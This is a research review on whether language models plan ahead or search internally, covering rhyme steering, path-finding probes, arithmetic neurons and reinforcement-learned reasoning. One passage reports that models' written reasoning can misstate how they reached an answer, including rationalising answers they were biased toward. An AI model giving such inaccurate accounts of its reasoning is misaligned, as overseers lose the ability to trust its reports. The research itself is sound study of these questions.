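One suggestion is that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of task needs its own way of preparing for the planned word. Ordinary training on text may also do little to encourage it. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees "an" when making the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If this is right, two models trained on equally varied tasks could still differ in how much they plan because their training methods differed.

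### Where the plan is held

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. They added this difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

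To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. In one case the remaining words were "And stood for years, enduring every", and the missing word was "trick". All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines that a model wrote after being steered towards a different rhyme led to the new rhyme about as reliably.

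Steering models between answers such as "eye" and "heart" changed how often they produced "an" or "a" before the answer, even at 1 billion parameters.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Maar and colleagues measured whether a plan has any influence, while Hanna and Ameisen mainly tested whether it reliably produces the right word. Their couplet tests also differ, because Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it chose the last word, which could hide a small difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues' test can detect preparation that happens only in the last few words. For instance, one model steered towards a rhyme with "pain" wrote "sun and rain", where "sun and" is enough to suggest the ending. Both sets of results fit a model that prepares for a rhyme over a short phrase rather than a whole line.

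Steering at the last word of the first line raises another problem. It may only change the model's record of which sound to match, without touching any plan for the second line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by testing the rhyming word and the line break after it. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families they studied. They then replaced the activations at each position with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme:

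| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the rhyme that it had stored at the line break. The other models also had this information there, but continued to use the rhyming word itself. Probes of those models therefore detected information that looked like a plan but had almost no effect on the output.

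In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry most of it. Changing only these heads' output at the line break had 90% of the effect of replacing everything there in the best single layer. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model that Ma and Rui did not test.

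The mechanisms also seem to be specific to each task. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, but the heads that carry rhyme information did little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe the abilities they found as piecemeal. This counts against the prediction that training will produce one general search procedure that works for any goal, at least in models of this size.

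Extending these results to the strongest current models would be risky. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have rarely traced circuits in open models above 8 billion parameters, partly because few transcoders exist for large models. Planning generally increased with model size in their study and in that of Maar and colleagues, so larger models may well plan further ahead than those studied.

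### One planned word and several options

A model can represent a future word without searching for the best second line. A search would consider several endings, work out roughly what line each one allows, and choose the ending with the best line. Claude 3.5 Haiku did represent two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", but having several candidates doesn't require search. Every language model gives probabilities to many possible next words, much as an image classifier scores every label. The rhyme experiments don't show that the model worked out a line for each ending and compared the lines. It may have ranked the endings by how well they fitted the first line, then written towards the highest-ranked one.

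Path-finding is a better test because each option is a sequence of steps. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs with two correct paths and one incorrect decoy. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes. The researchers took the model's activations from before it began its answer and compressed them into short codes. They then measured the mutual information between the codes and each path, which is how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the path.

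A model trained in the ordinary way solved 92% of problems with short paths. When it solved one, its activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it had not taken as about the decoy. On longer paths, the model solved only 60% of the problems, and the ratio fell to 1.45. On short paths, the activations also held more information about the second intermediate node than the first, which suggests that the model works backwards from the goal.

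The model therefore seems to keep track of routes that it doesn't use, but it could do this without comparing them. A network that marks every node from which the goal can be reached would have information about both correct paths and could take either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results also don't show that the information about the second path affects the output.

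An internal evaluation can exist without determining the answer, as in the chess puzzles where the network found the winning move and then played another. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), researchers asked language models whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid, and trained a probe to predict their validity from the models' activations. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. This suggests that a model's wrong answers are a poor guide to what it has computed, but it doesn't prove that the models evaluated the candidates correctly and then ignored the result. The probe learned from correct labels and may have combined information that the models never combine.

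### Arithmetic by many rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do simple arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics. The researchers studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". In the second half of Llama3-8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range.

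Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers that end in 8, and a third boosts numbers between 140 and 165. Then 158 is the only number that all three neurons boost. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. The same mechanism already explained most of the correct answers early in training, so it doesn't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

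Later work has found that these rules are less fragmented than they first appeared. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core group of neurons that took part in all three. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the correct run to the incorrect one fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is partly unsurprising, because the copied activations may already contain the answer, but it shows that the formats share a mechanism in the later layers.

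Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an even more general procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Each group of these neurons tracks the sum's position in a repeating cycle of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. For a sum of 14, the cycle of 2 shows that the sum is even, and the cycle of 5 shows that it has a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the last digit must be 4. Longer cycles help determine the other digits.

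To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model then tended to output the hidden sum, such as 14, and never a month. Even for month questions it had answered wrongly, it output the correct sum in 63% of tests. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Whether this is an algorithm or a set of heuristics depends partly on the level of description, as it did for the Clock and Pizza networks. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that responds to a particular remainder as a heuristic. But a suitable set of such neurons is a general method for adding numbers, and Llama reuses them for tasks that look quite different.

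*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how text is divided into tokens determines whether these cyclic representations appear. When each number was a single token, several strategies could solve the task, and the optimizer affected which representations the model learned.

These results are evidence against memorisation, but they are little guide to how readily language models learn to search. Addition has a direct method, so a model gains nothing by generating several possible sums and comparing them. A model that uses heuristics for arithmetic could still use search on problems that have no direct method.

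### Search written out as text

What a model writes about its reasoning may not match what it computes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the approximate total while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it found the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Maar and colleagues also cite experiments in which models that researchers had biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the written steps can look like a search although the model already had its answer.

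On other tasks, the model works out the answer as it writes the steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 tasks, having trained the smaller one on those tasks by reinforcement learning. When the smaller model had to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, the probe's accuracy was still 51% just before the model counted the last digit, and 97% just after. In a version of the ring task described earlier, the probe could predict the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

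On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often make a reasonable guess at the answer within the first few tokens, but it was less accurate than the model was when it answered without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a vague impression rather than a finished plan. Probes could also predict little of what the models would write next. Even in the smaller, specially trained model, their top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. These models don't seem to work out a whole solution before writing it down.

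Many models now learn to reason in writing through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Developers don't have to reward backtracking or reviewing earlier steps directly, because these behaviors become more common if they lead to correct answers more often.

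Suppose a model's first attempt at a problem succeeds 40% of the time. If it reliably checks its answer and tries once more after a failure, it succeeds 64% of the time. At first, it does this in 5% of its responses. Because these responses succeed more often, they make up 7.8% of the successful ones. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successes from the round before, it checks and retries in more than half of its responses after seven rounds.

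Training can't reward a habit that never appears, which fits Hanna and Corrado's result that learning selects a thought only if the agent already does better after having it. The habit of checking also spreads more slowly if the checks are inaccurate. In the calculation, if the model notices only half of its wrong answers, a second attempt raises its success rate to 52% rather than 64%. Training might still produce a new procedure by combining habits the model already has, such as checking an answer and listing alternatives.

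A response that proposes an answer, tests it, rejects it and tries another meets the narrow definition of search if the test determines what the model does next. This is easier to check in a written response than inside a single forward pass. Researchers could change a written verdict from "wrong" to "right" and see whether the model stops trying new answers. If it continues as before, something other than the written verdict is controlling the search.

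### Penalising long reasoning

Written reasoning takes time and computing power, so a developer may want to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each token. This penalizes running time directly, which ordinary training does not. It also penalizes long searches more heavily than the speed prior does, because the thousandth token reduces the reward as much as the first.

Such a penalty need not affect all problems equally. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an attempt takes 400 tokens and a perfectly reliable check takes 100. The model can either give its first answer unchecked, or check it and try once more if it is wrong:

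| First attempt succeeds | Succeeds with a check and retry | Average extra tokens | Penalty per 100 tokens that makes retrying not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 480 | 0.010 |
| 40% | 64% | 340 | 0.071 |
| 70% | 91% | 220 | 0.095 |
| 95% | 99.75% | 120 | 0.040 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per 100 tokens, the model should check and retry on problems of medium difficulty, but not on the easiest or hardest ones. Easy problems produce few mistakes to correct, and on very hard ones a second attempt takes just as many tokens and usually fails too. A penalty could therefore remove written search from the hardest problems.

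Xu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a model can skip without such training. They stopped Qwen3-32B after its first five tokens of reasoning if a probe could already predict its answer with high confidence, and had the model answer directly. With a strict confidence threshold, the model skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions and 12.4% of questions from a broad knowledge test, but on none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

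Their smaller model shows that shorter reasoning can also be effective. After reinforcement learning on the tasks, it typically wrote a little over 1,000 characters per problem, while the Qwen3 models wrote more than 10,000. Its overall accuracy was similar, and it did better on the three tasks that most clearly require a series of steps.

A strong penalty could also restore the pressure to search within a single pass, but only if the computation fits in that pass. On the digit-counting and ring tasks, the models did little better than chance when they had to answer immediately, so removing the written steps would mainly produce wrong answers.
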